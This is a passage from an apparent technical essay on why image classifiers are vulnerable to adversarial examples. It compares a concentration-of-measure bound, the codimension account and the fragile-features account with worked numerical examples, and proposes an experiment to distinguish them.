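Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.2% of a sphere of radius 10 in 784 dimensions. These errors are furthest from the rest of the sphere when they form a single round cap. Even then, half of the sphere lies within about 1.03 of an error, and 99.8% lies within about 2.06. If errors of the same total size form pockets, corridors or sheets instead, at least as much of the sphere lies within these distances. The argument uses the fraction of the sphere that the errors occupy, but not their topology. Its weakness is that it assumes inputs are spread evenly over the sphere,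 which is not true of real images.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell emphasise codimension, the number of dimensions of the input space minus the number that the data occupy. Suppose the data lie along a line in 784-dimensional space, where every coordinate but the first is always zero, and the label depends on the sign of the first. A classifier that adds up all 784 coordinates makes no mistakes on these data, but an input whose first coordinate is 1 has a margin of only 1/√784 ≈ 0.036. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is equally accurate and gives the same input a margin of 1. Both classifiers have flat boundaries, and nothing in the data favours either one.

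According to Bell and colleagues, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a classifier will be robust if the training examples are dense enough, but also show that this requires too many examples for any practical dataset. The recovery theorem for labelled complexes has a similar problem with sample size.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples can arise from features that are useful for classification but easily disturbed. Suppose each of 784 measurements averages 0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 0.3. A single measurement is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But the sum of all 784 averages 39.2 or −39.2 with a standard deviation of 8.4, so its sign gives the wrong class less than twice in a million. If the classes are equally common, this is the Bayes classifier, the best possible one, and its boundary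 is flat. Yet changing every measurement by 0.1 toward the other class gives typical members of one class sums typical of the other, so the classifier mislabels them.

The two accounts differ on whether making a classifier robust should reduce its accuracy. In the codimension example, ignoring the unused coordinates increases the margin without reducing accuracy. In the fragile-features example, the classifier needs the same faint signals that an attacker can reverse, so ignoring them would cause more errors. The loss of accuracy in Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained network fits the fragile-features account better, though adversarial training could reduce accuracy for other reasons.

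Each account may be true of different adversarial examples. In a 2019 reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran argued that some adversarial examples are "just bugs", meaning faults of a particular classifier that do not come from useful features of the data. To separate the accounts, one could record which directions an attack uses and retrain the network without them. If accuracy on ordinary images fell, those directions probably carried useful information, whereas unchanged accuracy would mean the network did not need them. A topological account would have to make a similarly specific prediction, such as which inputs lie near a corridor, before anyone measured their margins.
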